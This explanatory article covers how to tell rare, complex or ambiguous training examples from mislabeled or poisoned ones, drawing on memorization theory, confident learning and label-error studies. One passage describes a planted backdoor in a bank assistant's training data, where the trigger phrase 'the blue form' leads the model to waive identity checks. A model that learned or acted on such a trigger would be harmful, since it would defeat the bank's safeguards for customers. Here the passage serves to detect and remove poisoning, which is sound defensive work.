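# Telling hard but valid training examples apart from mislabeled or poisoned ones

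## What a flagged training example can be

A machine-learning model learns from a training dataset, a collection of examples that people or programs have put together. Nearly every large dataset contains mistakes, and so do even the test sets that researchers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of the most widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

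Nobody can reread millions of examples, so people who clean data use filters that score every example and flag the most suspicious ones. At that point, nobody knows what is wrong with a flagged example, or whether anything is. Some contain accidental errors. A few may have been planted by someone who wants the finished model to misbehave. Others are correct examples of unusual or difficult cases, and deleting them removes data from which the model would have learned to handle such cases.

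### Four forms of training example

What can go wrong with an example depends on its form. A bank might, for instance, train a support assistant on its old customer conversations.

The simplest kind of training example is a labeled item, such as a customer's message with a tag naming what the customer wants, and an error in one is a wrong tag. BANKING77, a public dataset of 10,003 real banking queries sorted under 77 tags, consists entirely of such items.

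A demonstration is a prompt with a written answer that a language model learns to imitate. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a current training recipe in which the model practices predicting the answer piece by piece. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, training on demonstrations teaches the question-and-answer format and often particular strings of words. Because a demonstration has no single label, an error can be in just one part of the answer. For example, the bank may have a courteous, well-organized answer with one false sentence about fees in the middle.

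A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect these pairs because nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer, so they use recorded choices as a stand-in. The typical error is a reversed label or a judge's choice of the friendlier answer over the accurate one.

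In reinforcement learning with a recorded answer, the model makes its own attempts at a problem and receives a reward when a program finds that an attempt matches the recorded answer. For mathematics, the program may compare two numbers. For customer support, it can check whether the customer database matches a target state after the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this scoring method for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

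If a training problem's recorded answer is wrong, the model is penalized for answering correctly. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a clear case in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the AI agent answered $708. It failed the task because the scoring program looked for "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was canceling. τ²-Bench is a test, but a training problem with the same mistake would push the model toward the wrong sum. Newer training algorithms don't seem to help much. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tried five of them on problems with wrong recorded answers, and none did noticeably better than the standard algorithm.

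### The numbers behind a flag

Most scores begin with loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the recorded label or answer. For a labeled item the usual formula, which Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, also use, is

loss = −log(p),

where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For a written answer, the model's loss adds up or averages the same quantity over the pieces of the text.

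A large enough network can memorize even random labels, so an example with a wrong tag may have a low loss by the end of training. A held-out prediction avoids this problem because it comes from a model that never trained on the example. The bank could split its messages into ten parts, train on nine, predict the tags in the tenth, and repeat until every message has a held-out prediction.

An embedding is the vector, a long list of numbers, that a model uses internally to represent an input. Inputs that the model treats as similar get embeddings that are close together, so two differently worded questions about a late card should have nearby embeddings. A filter can therefore use the distance between embeddings as well as the label.

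Judging a filter requires knowing which examples are actually bad, meaning mislabeled or poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that the filter flagged. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check the items their algorithm had flagged, 51% were real label errors, so its precision was 51% and nearly half of its flags were false alarms.

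Neither number shows which correctly labeled examples were flagged, so Forouzesh and Thiran measured that separately. They built a dataset of 31,000 images with a fifth of the labels wrong, and shrank some classes to a sixteenth of the full size. Then they flagged every image with a loss above the median. The filter had a recall of 69% and a precision of 27%. Flagging half the images at random would have given 50% and 20%, so the filter did find errors. But it kept only 3% of the correctly labeled images in the smallest classes, while random flagging would have kept half. In two other datasets, where they made images hard in ways other than shrinking their classes, the same rule kept 38% and 46% of the correctly labeled hard images.

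Precision and recall both change with the cutoff, but AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't need one. It is the chance that a score ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), Maini, Garg and colleagues changed the labels on 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and checked how well various scores found them. The number of times the model learned an image and then forgot it had an AUC of only 0.58. The model's confidence in the recorded label, added up over training, had an AUC of 0.947.

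A score with an AUC of 0.947 may still fail on rare good examples, because most good examples in most datasets are easy and dominate the average. If 3% of the good examples are rare, and the score ranks every one of them as more suspicious than every error, the AUC falls by only 0.03.

### Five kinds of flagged example

A mislabeled example has a wrong label or target answer by accident. *Label Errors in BANKING77* (Ying and Thomas, 2022) lists the query "how many days processing new card?", which was tagged as being about contactless payments that don't work. No reading of the query fits that tag. The bank should correct the tag, and delete the query only if correcting the tag takes more work than the query is worth.

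Many errors are less obvious than this. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) reproduces a chat in which a customer wants to check the status of an order, but the support agent follows the workflow for managing a shipment instead of the one for shipping status. People often confuse the two. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) tested 13 scoring methods in more than 14,000 setups and found that errors that depend on the example, like a car labeled as a truck, are harder to detect than errors scattered at random. This is a problem for the bank, because tired people mostly make plausible errors.

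A poisoned example is one that somebody deliberately inserted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose a contractor slips forty demonstrations into the bank's files. In each one, the customer mentions "the blue form" and the answer waives the identity check. A model that learns the pattern will behave normally until an outsider types the phrase. Correcting one of these answers leaves thirty-nine, so the bank should remove every poisoned example it can find, trace who supplied them, and check everything else from the same source.

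A rare example is a correct example of a kind of case that appears only once or a few times in the dataset. In the banking dialogues behind *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023), 243 messages ask for an account balance and three ask about a credit score. A filter that removes those three leaves the assistant with no credit-score questions to learn from. The bank should keep them and look for more, as Seedat and colleagues advise for what they call atypical samples. The appendix to *Dissecting Sample Hardness* describes a young adult in a prostate cancer dataset of mostly older patients. The record looks like a typing error in the age column, and it may be the only one of its kind.

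A complex example is also correct, but it belongs to a kind that needs more data or a more capable model to learn, however common it is. The bank gets questions about foreign refunds every day. A customer pays €200 when that costs $220, returns the goods, and asks why the refund is only $214, when the difference is due to a change in the exchange rate. The files may hold hundreds of these conversations, and a small model may still get them wrong. When Maini and colleagues mixed handwritten digits, which are easy, with the CIFAR-10 photographs, many correctly labeled photographs took as long to learn as mislabeled images did. Complex examples should stay in the training set, and if the model keeps failing on them, the remedy is a better model or more training data of that kind.

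An ambiguous example is one for which competent judges disagree about the right label. In the banking dialogues, one customer asks to close a savings account and move the remaining balance into checking, which is both a request to close an account and a request for an internal transfer. BANKING77 has separate tags for card arrival and card delivery estimates, with near-identical questions under each. Rereading these messages won't settle their labels, because the fault is in the labeling scheme. The bank can allow two tags, merge tags that overlap, or record how its judges split. If it deletes such messages, its assistant's training data will have no examples of customers who want two things at once.

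These kinds can overlap. The flight problem is complex whatever its recorded answer, and it is also mislabeled if that answer is $1,628. Some flagged examples are unrelated to the dataset's subject. In the banking-dialogue study, 63% of the messages used were everyday talk unrelated to banking. Such a message is mislabeled if it has a banking tag. Otherwise, the bank has to decide for itself whether small talk belongs in the dataset, because that can't be determined from a score.

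### Why one score catches several kinds

High loss can come from any of the five kinds. The model gives the contactless tag little probability because hundreds of similar messages carry a different one, and it gives the credit-score tag little probability because it has trained on almost no such messages. It may not have learned exchange rates yet. On the message that fits two tags, even an ideal model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of about 0.7. The contractor's answers get little probability because the identity check goes ahead in so many other conversations. Influence measures how much including one example in training changes the model's result on another. It tends to be high when an example is the model's only source on some point, whether that example is true, false, or an effective planted one. In the embeddings, a rare message sits far from all the others because its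 content is unusual. A mislabeled message usually has ordinary content, so its embedding looks odd only in comparison with other messages under the same tag, and a correct but strangely worded message looks odd in the same way. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) fits a statistical model to the embeddings and treats outliers as likely mislabeled, so it may wrongly flag rare examples that lie outside the main cluster.

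More detailed measurements can run into the same problem. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked a model's uncertainty about two photographs of harmless moles throughout training. One was mislabeled as melanoma, and the other was correctly labeled but hard. Their uncertainty curves were nearly indistinguishable. Adding a second signal, whether the model's prediction agreed with the label, helped distinguish such cases. But when a single example has nothing similar around it, provably no score can separate some cases.

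### The order of work

So the bank should score its examples first, then sort the flagged ones using further measurements, chosen for which kinds of example they can tell apart. Cases that remain unclear need evidence from outside the training run, such as the original account record, a second expert's reading, or the name of whoever uploaded the file. The bank should decide what to keep, correct or remove only after gathering this evidence. Finally, it should check that the model trained on the cleaned data can still do what the original model could.

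Ying and Thomas deleted flagged queries from BANKING77 without first checking them by hand, a step they left for later work. Held-out predictions flagged 965 queries, and embedding similarity flagged 590. Only 127 were on both lists, and the two methods proposed the same new tag for only 80 of those. That much disagreement suggests the methods were picking up different things. After Ying and Thomas deleted all 1,428 flagged queries, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. But they tested each version of the classifier on queries from its own version of the dataset, so the second test left out the flagged queries. A fair comparison would have tested both classifiers on the same hand-verified queries, including the difficult ones.

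## Why a single rare example cannot be told from an error

Suppose one message in the bank's files asks how to take over a dead relative's safe-deposit box, and its tag is "close account". No other message resembles it. The tag could follow the bank's own rule for such requests, or a clerk could have picked it by mistake, and nobody can tell which from the other messages. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modeled such examples mathematically to explain why neural networks predict well on new data even though they memorize individual labels, including wrong ones. The model also explains why a filter has so little basis for judging an example that has no neighbors.

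### Subpopulations and singletons

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of examples similar enough that learning one helps with the others. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The groups needn't match any named category, because similarity depends on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs.

The frequencies of these subpopulations are usually long-tailed. A few are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. A dataset will therefore contain some subpopulations exactly once. Feldman calls such an example a singleton. In the model, an algorithm can't reliably predict the label of a subpopulation it hasn't trained on, so it either memorizes the singleton's label or does badly on the whole subpopulation.

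Whether memorizing an example helps depends on how common its group is outside the dataset. If the group's frequency is about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, about one in every n future examples will belong to it, and knowing its label lowers the error rate by up to 1/n. If the frequency is 1/n², almost no future example will belong to it, so knowing its label barely helps. But both groups look the same in the dataset, since each has one example there.

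One of Feldman's illustrations shows how few singletons may be worth learning. Suppose the dataset has n = 10,000 messages. Half of the bank's traffic comes from 5,000 kinds of message that each account for 1 in 10,000, and the other half comes from 50 million kinds that each account for 1 in 100 million. The dataset will contain about 1,840 singletons of the more frequent kinds and almost 5,000 of the rarer kinds. Only the first group, about 27% of the singletons, is worth learning, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from the second. Someone who knew the true frequencies could drop the second group with almost no loss of accuracy, but anyone else has to keep all 6,840 singletons or lose useful ones.

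### What it costs to leave singletons out

For singletons, Feldman's main result is

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that A gets wrong].

Here A is the learning algorithm and err(A) is its expected error rate on new examples. The term opt is the lowest expected error rate that any algorithm could reach from the same amount of data. E stands for the average, in this case over the datasets that could have come up. The remaining symbol, τ₁ ("tau one"), is the price of each singleton that the trained model gets wrong:

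τ₁ = E[α² (1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1−α)ⁿ⁻¹].

In this formula, α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E averages over subpopulations. The factor (1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n−1 examples all come from other subpopulations, so α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that the subpopulation appears exactly once. The fraction is therefore the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. In the bank illustration it is about 0.27/n, because 27% of the singletons have frequency 1/n and the rest have a frequency of practically zero.

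Feldman also considers a more realistic case, a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With N = 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. Getting them all wrong would add 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points, to the error rate. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is right a tenth of the time, so the increase is about 7 points. The best possible error rate is about 15%, so an algorithm that ignored singletons would have an error rate near 22%. The rarest group has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so fitting the average singleton reduces error about five times as much as fitting one from that group.

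If a singleton is deleted, the algorithm has to guess its label, so in this model a filter that removes every singleton also loses 7 points.

Almost all of that added error comes from groups with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that if every group is either much more common than that or below about 1/(2n²), then ignoring all the singletons raises the error by at most 1/n in total, however many there are. So the argument depends on the data having enough groups with frequencies near 1/n, and a bank can't just assume that its own data does.

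In the basic version, every example in a group is identical. Feldman's more general version requires only that the algorithm's prediction on one example tends to carry over to the rest of its group. It multiplies τ₁ by the strength of that carry-over. Feldman proves that the carry-over occurs for some nearest-neighbor and linear methods, and argues that it probably occurs for deep networks too.

### When the label may be wrong

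Suppose a bank's training set contains 243 balance queries and one has the wrong label. Comparing it with the other 242 reveals the mistake, so an algorithm doesn't need to memorize the wrong label, and memorizing it can do harm. A singleton, the only example of its kind, has no similar examples to check its label against. As long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label, an algorithm can do no better than memorize it.

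Feldman handles this case by multiplying τ₁ by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If another label is more likely, the margin is zero. For example, if a faulty program replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, and there was no other evidence about a singleton's label, the margin would be 0.9. In the Zipf case, the expected error added by not fitting a singleton would then drop from 0.47/n to about 0.42/n. The algorithm should still memorize every singleton, even though nearly a tenth of them have wrong labels.

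A more sophisticated score doesn't solve this problem. There could be two versions of the bank, one where "close account" is the correct tag for the deposit-box message and one where the clerk chose it by mistake. If the files are identical in both, any score computed from them has the same value in both, including loss, embedding distance, second-split forgetting and gradient-based influence.

Most real cases are less extreme. An odd message shares some words with ordinary ones, and a pretrained language model's training text probably mentioned safe-deposit boxes elsewhere. In Feldman's terms, the algorithm then has prior information about the label, and with enough of it, the algorithm can tell whether the singleton is mislabeled.

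### Removing what a network has memorized

To test the theory on real networks, researchers first need a measure of memorization. Feldman defines the memorization score of example i as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without i],

where S is the dataset, xᵢ the input, yᵢ its recorded label and h the trained model. The probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. If the network gets the deposit-box message "right" in 95% of runs that include it and 5% of runs that don't, the score is 0.90. A routine balance query scores near 0, because the network gets it right either way. An ordinary labeling mistake scores high too, if the network has the capacity to memorize it.

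Measuring this directly means leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times, which adds up to millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs far fewer runs. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, then compared, for each example, the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. Every model therefore contributed to every example's score. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 2,000 models, so about 1,400 had trained on any given image and 600 hadn't. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000.

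About 32% of the ImageNet images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. On CIFAR-100, too, removing memorized images lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones, so removing them all did more harm than removing images at random even though some had wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang think this is because most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing. Still, 0.8 points is a modest difference, and a result from removing a third of a dataset doesn't show that single examples matter.

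They then used the same models to estimate how much each training image changed accuracy on each test image. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class that met two conditions. The network had memorized the training image (a score of at least 0.25), and that training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. The pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on just one training image.

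Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in those pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the 888 images account for 2.4 of those points. So the removed images had helped almost only with the test images they were paired with, just as singletons do in Feldman's model. The 27-point drop isn't typical of test images, because Feldman and Zhang chose these 888 because they seemed to depend on particular training images.

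They also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except its last layer, and retraining only that layer on the 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with a memorization score above 0.25, where full training had found 18,099. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those held out when the last layer was retrained, and had moved the odd images close to others with the same label. If the bank trains a network on all its tagged messages and then refits only the last layer to get "held-out" predictions, many wrong tags will look right for the same reason.

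### Duplicates

Feldman and Zhang report that the largest effects in this experiment, where a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs, and they contribute to the fall from 72.1% to 45.4% because memorizing a training image helps when the test set contains nearly the same image.

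Duplicates across the training and test sets can't account for the whole effect on CIFAR-100, because more than 80% of the influences were below 40 points, and those pairs mostly looked alike without coming from the same series. But the size of that effect is a poor guide to how large the loss would be on another dataset. Anyone who repeats the experiment should first remove the duplicates.

### Film reviews and other text

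In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ran a similar check on three language tasks: judging whether a film-review sentence is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. On all three, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70.

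The most memorized negative reviews contained unusually many positive phrases. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorized tenth. One of these reviews opens by praising a film's "tremendous promise" and then complains about its clichés.

Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining without an example, instead of retraining thousands of models. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorization, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) prefer retraining because several studies found that influence functions agree poorly with it in deep networks. I don't think this undermines the removal result, because Zheng and Jiang did retrain after removing the examples.

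One of Zheng and Jiang's top-ranked examples shows how hard it is to tell a rare example from a mislabeled one. In the first sentence an older man is playing a keyboard, in the second a man is playing the piano, and the label marks the second as following from the first. Zheng and Jiang attribute the high score to rarity, because the words "keyboard" and "piano" are paired only twice in the training data. But plenty of keyboards aren't pianos, so a careful annotator might well call the label wrong.

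### Rare features in new combinations

In Feldman's model, a singleton helps only with its own group. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can also help with examples outside that group. They studied a linear model in which every example combines a few features, some very rare. They proved that, under certain conditions on how fast feature frequencies fall off, the model can learn a feature from a single example and then handle new combinations of such features. Its error on these combinations grows with the noise in the labels and the number of rare features.

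They then ran a similar experiment with neural networks. Each network saw three images and had to predict the sum of their values. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each with an assigned value and each appearing exactly once in training. Each test example included two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training. A network that processed the images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it could memorize. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights that here prevented memorization, the loss was 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer did poorly either way, with a loss of about 23.

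The networks were small, and the test reused the character images from training, so it measured recombination rather than recognition of new handwriting. If the result carries over, the bank's three credit-score messages might also help with a customer who asks about a credit score while closing a joint account. A wrong tag could spread the same way, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorizing mislabeled rare features can hurt.

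### Objections to the theory

Feldman disputes the conclusion of a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues that learning doesn't require memorization. The study found that certain regularization techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its data too closely, made networks worse at fitting random labels but barely changed their test accuracy when they were trained on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of the networks trained on real labels still fit them almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on the test, so they were still memorizing a lot. Only two of the techniques left training accuracy visibly short of perfect, at about 97%, and with those two, test accuracy fell as the ability to fit random labels fell.

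*To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, from data with some wrong answers. The researchers could identify the neurons that had memorized the wrong answers, and removing them made the network generalize perfectly. Learning therefore doesn't always require memorizing errors, and Feldman doesn't claim that it does. In arithmetic one rule determines every answer, so the dataset has no singletons in the relevant sense, and the correct examples are enough to show which answers are wrong.

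In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which some neurons were active only for particular examples, so that memorization would concentrate in those neurons. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on mislabeled CIFAR-10 training images, measured against the wrong labels, fell from 99% to 3%, while accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell only a little. But the correctly labeled images that the network now got wrong were atypical or ambiguous, so the method had discarded some of the rare examples along with the errors.

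*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar technique for language models trained on short stories. With the reserved neurons off, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one, but it recalled much less of the stories that were repeated many times in the training data. Recalling repeated text is a different problem from learning a label that appears once, so this is only weak evidence against Feldman. In the same experiments, ordinary training worked better with the repeated stories than without them, which suggests that filtering out data can hurt a model.

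*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. Becker and colleagues gave every ImageNet training image an arbitrary number from 1 to 100,000 and added an output layer that tried to recover the number from the network's internal features. The number has nothing to do with what the image shows, so a correct answer means that the features identify that particular image. By the end of training, the layer was right about 70% of the time. When they penalized the network for having features that revealed the number, accuracy on the ImageNet test rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.

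So less memorization can improve predictions, even on a dataset where Feldman and Zhang had found memorized examples valuable. But the same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it helped only when most of the training images were available. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the penalty left the network unable to predict the classes with few training images. It helped a great deal when Becker and colleagues added wrong labels. They suggest that a network with plenty of data can replace memorized details with features that a whole class shares, while a network with little data learns patterns that appear in the sample by chance.

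It's also unclear how much memorization they removed from the ImageNet network. The penalty applied only to the last of its twelve layers, and memorization increased in layers two to six. When they penalized all twelve layers, memorization fell throughout, but the gain in test accuracy disappeared.

Privacy research offers some support for Feldman. Differentially private training formally limits how much any one example can change the model, which also limits memorization. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which accuracy was 82.7% with this protection and 92.8% without it. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) uses a theoretical model to explain why atypical examples are so sensitive to such training: the network can recognize them only by memorizing their peculiarities. Rare examples may not account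 for the whole 10-point gap, though, because private training usually adds noise to everything a model learns.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize Feldman's theory and much of the work after it for grouping valid atypical examples with noise, although a fair model needs the valid examples and a robust model is better off without the noise. This is a good criticism of methods that suppress both without checking, but not of the theory, since Feldman's point is that the dataset alone sometimes gives no way to separate them.

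More data of the same kind can help tell a rare valid example from an error. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) proves that, for some simple problems, an algorithm with very few examples of a subpopulation has to memorize almost everything about them, but needs to memorize less as examples accumulate because it can average out their quirks. The bank could search its archive for more messages about inherited deposit boxes. If it finds two that different clerks gave the same tag as the original, a random slip is unlikely. If they carry a different tag, the original tag is probably wrong. This check would miss a misunderstanding that all the clerks share, which someone would have to read the bank's rules to catch.

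## Finding wrong labels with held-out predictions

Most of the bank's messages are less isolated than the one about the safe-deposit box, and a model trained on similar messages will usually give a wrong tag a low probability. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) built a procedure on this idea in *Confident Learning*, and it is now one of the standard ways to find wrong labels. It needs only the recorded labels and predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier. The open-source package cleanlab implements it.

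### From probabilities to suspects

The bank first splits its messages into parts to get a held-out prediction for each one, which is called cross-validation. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang used four parts. Next, the bank computes a threshold for each tag j:

t(j) = average of p(j) over all messages whose recorded tag is j,

where p(j) is the held-out probability of tag j. A message probably belongs under a tag if its probability for that tag is at least the threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several tags, the tag with the highest probability wins. If it reaches none, the method doesn't count it at all.

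The bank then counts the messages in a table with a row for each recorded tag and a column for each likely true tag. Any message counted off the diagonal may be mislabeled, because its two tags differ.

Each tag needs its own threshold because classifiers are usually more confident about some classes than others. If the bank took the most probable tag as the true one, it would wrongly assign messages from all the other tags to a tag whose probability the model overestimates.

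Suppose the bank has twenty messages, ten tagged "close account" and ten tagged "transfer", with these held-out probabilities:

| Messages | Recorded tag | p(close account) | p(transfer) | Likely tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ordinary requests to close an account | close account | 0.95 | 0.05 | close account |
| 1 request to move money into savings | close account | 0.10 | 0.90 | transfer |
| 1 request to take over a dead relative's deposit box | close account | 0.10 | 0.90 | transfer |
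| 9 ordinary transfer requests | transfer | 0.10 | 0.90 | transfer |
| 1 vague request for a transfer | transfer | 0.40 | 0.60 | none |

The threshold for "close account" is (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10)/10 = 0.78, and the threshold for "transfer" is (9 × 0.90 + 0.60)/10 = 0.87. Two messages tagged "close account" reach the "transfer" threshold, so the method flags both. The savings request is mislabeled. But if the bank's rules put deposit-box requests under "close account" because the relative's contract has to end, the deposit-box message is a rare but correctly labeled example with the same predicted probabilities as the savings request.

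The method can also estimate the error rate from the count table, after scaling up each row to include messages that reached no threshold. Here the estimate is 2 in 20, or 10%, when the true rate is 5%. Some variants use this estimate to decide how many messages to flag, then pick those with the lowest probability for the recorded tag, or with the largest gap between that probability and another tag's. None of these variants can separate the savings request from the deposit-box request, because they all work from the same tag and the same two probabilities.

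### Where the assumptions fail

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class, not the individual example. Under this assumption, a leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the risk is the same for every photograph of a leopard. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a counterexample in which people mislabel blurry X-rays more often than clear ones. At the bank, clerks rarely mistag a plain balance query but may well mistag a long complaint about a foreign refund. The model is likely to be unsure about the same complaint and spread its probability over several tags. No tag's probability then reaches its threshold, so the method misses the error.

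The method also needs usable probabilities, though they don't have to be exact. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that, under certain conditions, it finds every error and flags nothing else as long as each probability is on the same side of its threshold as the ideal one. The ideal probability is the rate at which messages of that true class receive the tag. In the example, eleven messages are really about transfers and one of them is tagged "close account", so the ideal probabilities for the savings request are 0.09 for "close account" and 0.91 for the transfer tag. The model's were close, at 0.10 and 0.90. All nine real closing requests have the right tag, so the ideal probability of "close account" for the deposit-box message is 1, but the model's was 0.10.

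Rare examples break this assumption almost by definition. When the deposit-box message is held out, the training parts contain nothing like it. An example has a high memorization score if models get it right only when they trained on it, so its held-out prediction will usually disagree with its label.

The method can also wrongly flag complex examples, even common ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang ran it on Amazon product reviews, using a simple classifier that averages the vectors of a review's words. Most of the top suspects looked like real mistakes, but several were sarcastic. One was a one-star review that reads "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", which the classifier labeled positive. Sarcasm is common in product reviews, so a classifier that uses word order and context could probably learn to recognize it. If the bank suspects that many of its flags are complex examples,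 it can repeat the procedure with a stronger model and see which flags disappear.

Even when the assumption about errors holds, the method makes mistakes. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, with rates that depended only on the class. Using the count table, they found 84% to 91% of the changed labels, and 67% to 78% of the labels they flagged had been changed.

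### What people found when they checked the flags

In the study of ten well-known test sets, Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. The workers chose the recorded label, the label the method suggested, both, or neither. If at least three chose the recorded label, the flag was a false alarm. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the researchers checked only a random sample of the flags.

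| Test set | Contents | Flags checked | Not errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 10% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 12% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 25% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 27% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 45% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 80% |
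| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 2,360 | 81% |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 85% |

On average, 49% of the flags were not errors, but the share ranges from 10% to 85%, so the average is of little use to the bank. It would have to check a random sample of its own flags to estimate the share in its data.

Many of the false alarms are rare examples. One photograph labeled "airplane" shows a runway from inside the cockpit, and another shows only a small part of an antique sewing machine.

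Many of the flagged examples that did count as errors were ambiguous. For ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the suggested label for only 26% of the flags. A majority chose both labels for another 11% and neither label for 5%, and no answer had a majority for 11%. Automatically replacing the recorded labels with the suggested ones would therefore have been wrong, or at least debatable, about three times in four. The workers also made mistakes. They agreed with the method that an image labeled "tick" showed a scorpion, but it showed a camel spider, which is neither.

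The count table is more useful for finding faults in the labeling scheme. For ImageNet's training set, the table's largest off-diagonal entry was 645 images labeled "projectile" that probably belonged under "missile". Other large entries paired "tub" with "bathtub", and the swimsuit class "maillot" with a second class of the same name. If the bank's table has a large count for "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", the bank should probably merge the tags or rewrite their definitions before correcting individual messages.

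### The errors it misses

To find out how many errors the method missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review about one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class. The experts judged 41% of the flagged images to be mislabeled, but also 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, these rates imply that the method found only about a quarter of the errors. More than half of the missed errors were images that fit both the original label and the suggested one. If only images where the experts preferred the suggested label count as errors, the method found about 40% of them.

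*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a similar result for scanned document pages sorted by type. Reviewers checked all 40,000 test pages and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8%. Confident learning estimated the error rate at 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and with cleanlab's default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Flagging every page whose predicted type differed from its label found more of them, between 24% and 38%. However, about half or more of those flags were false alarms.

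One likely reason for such misses is that people often repeat the same mistake. If every clerk misuses a tag in the same way, the mistake appears in both the training and held-out parts, and the model learns to predict it. There is some evidence of this in ImageNet. On images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected, the large network NASNet predicted the original wrong label 20% of the time, compared with 7% for the much smaller ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks pick up the patterns in labeling mistakes. But a ResNet-50 flagged the images, so the selection may have favored ResNet-18, a smaller network with a similar design.

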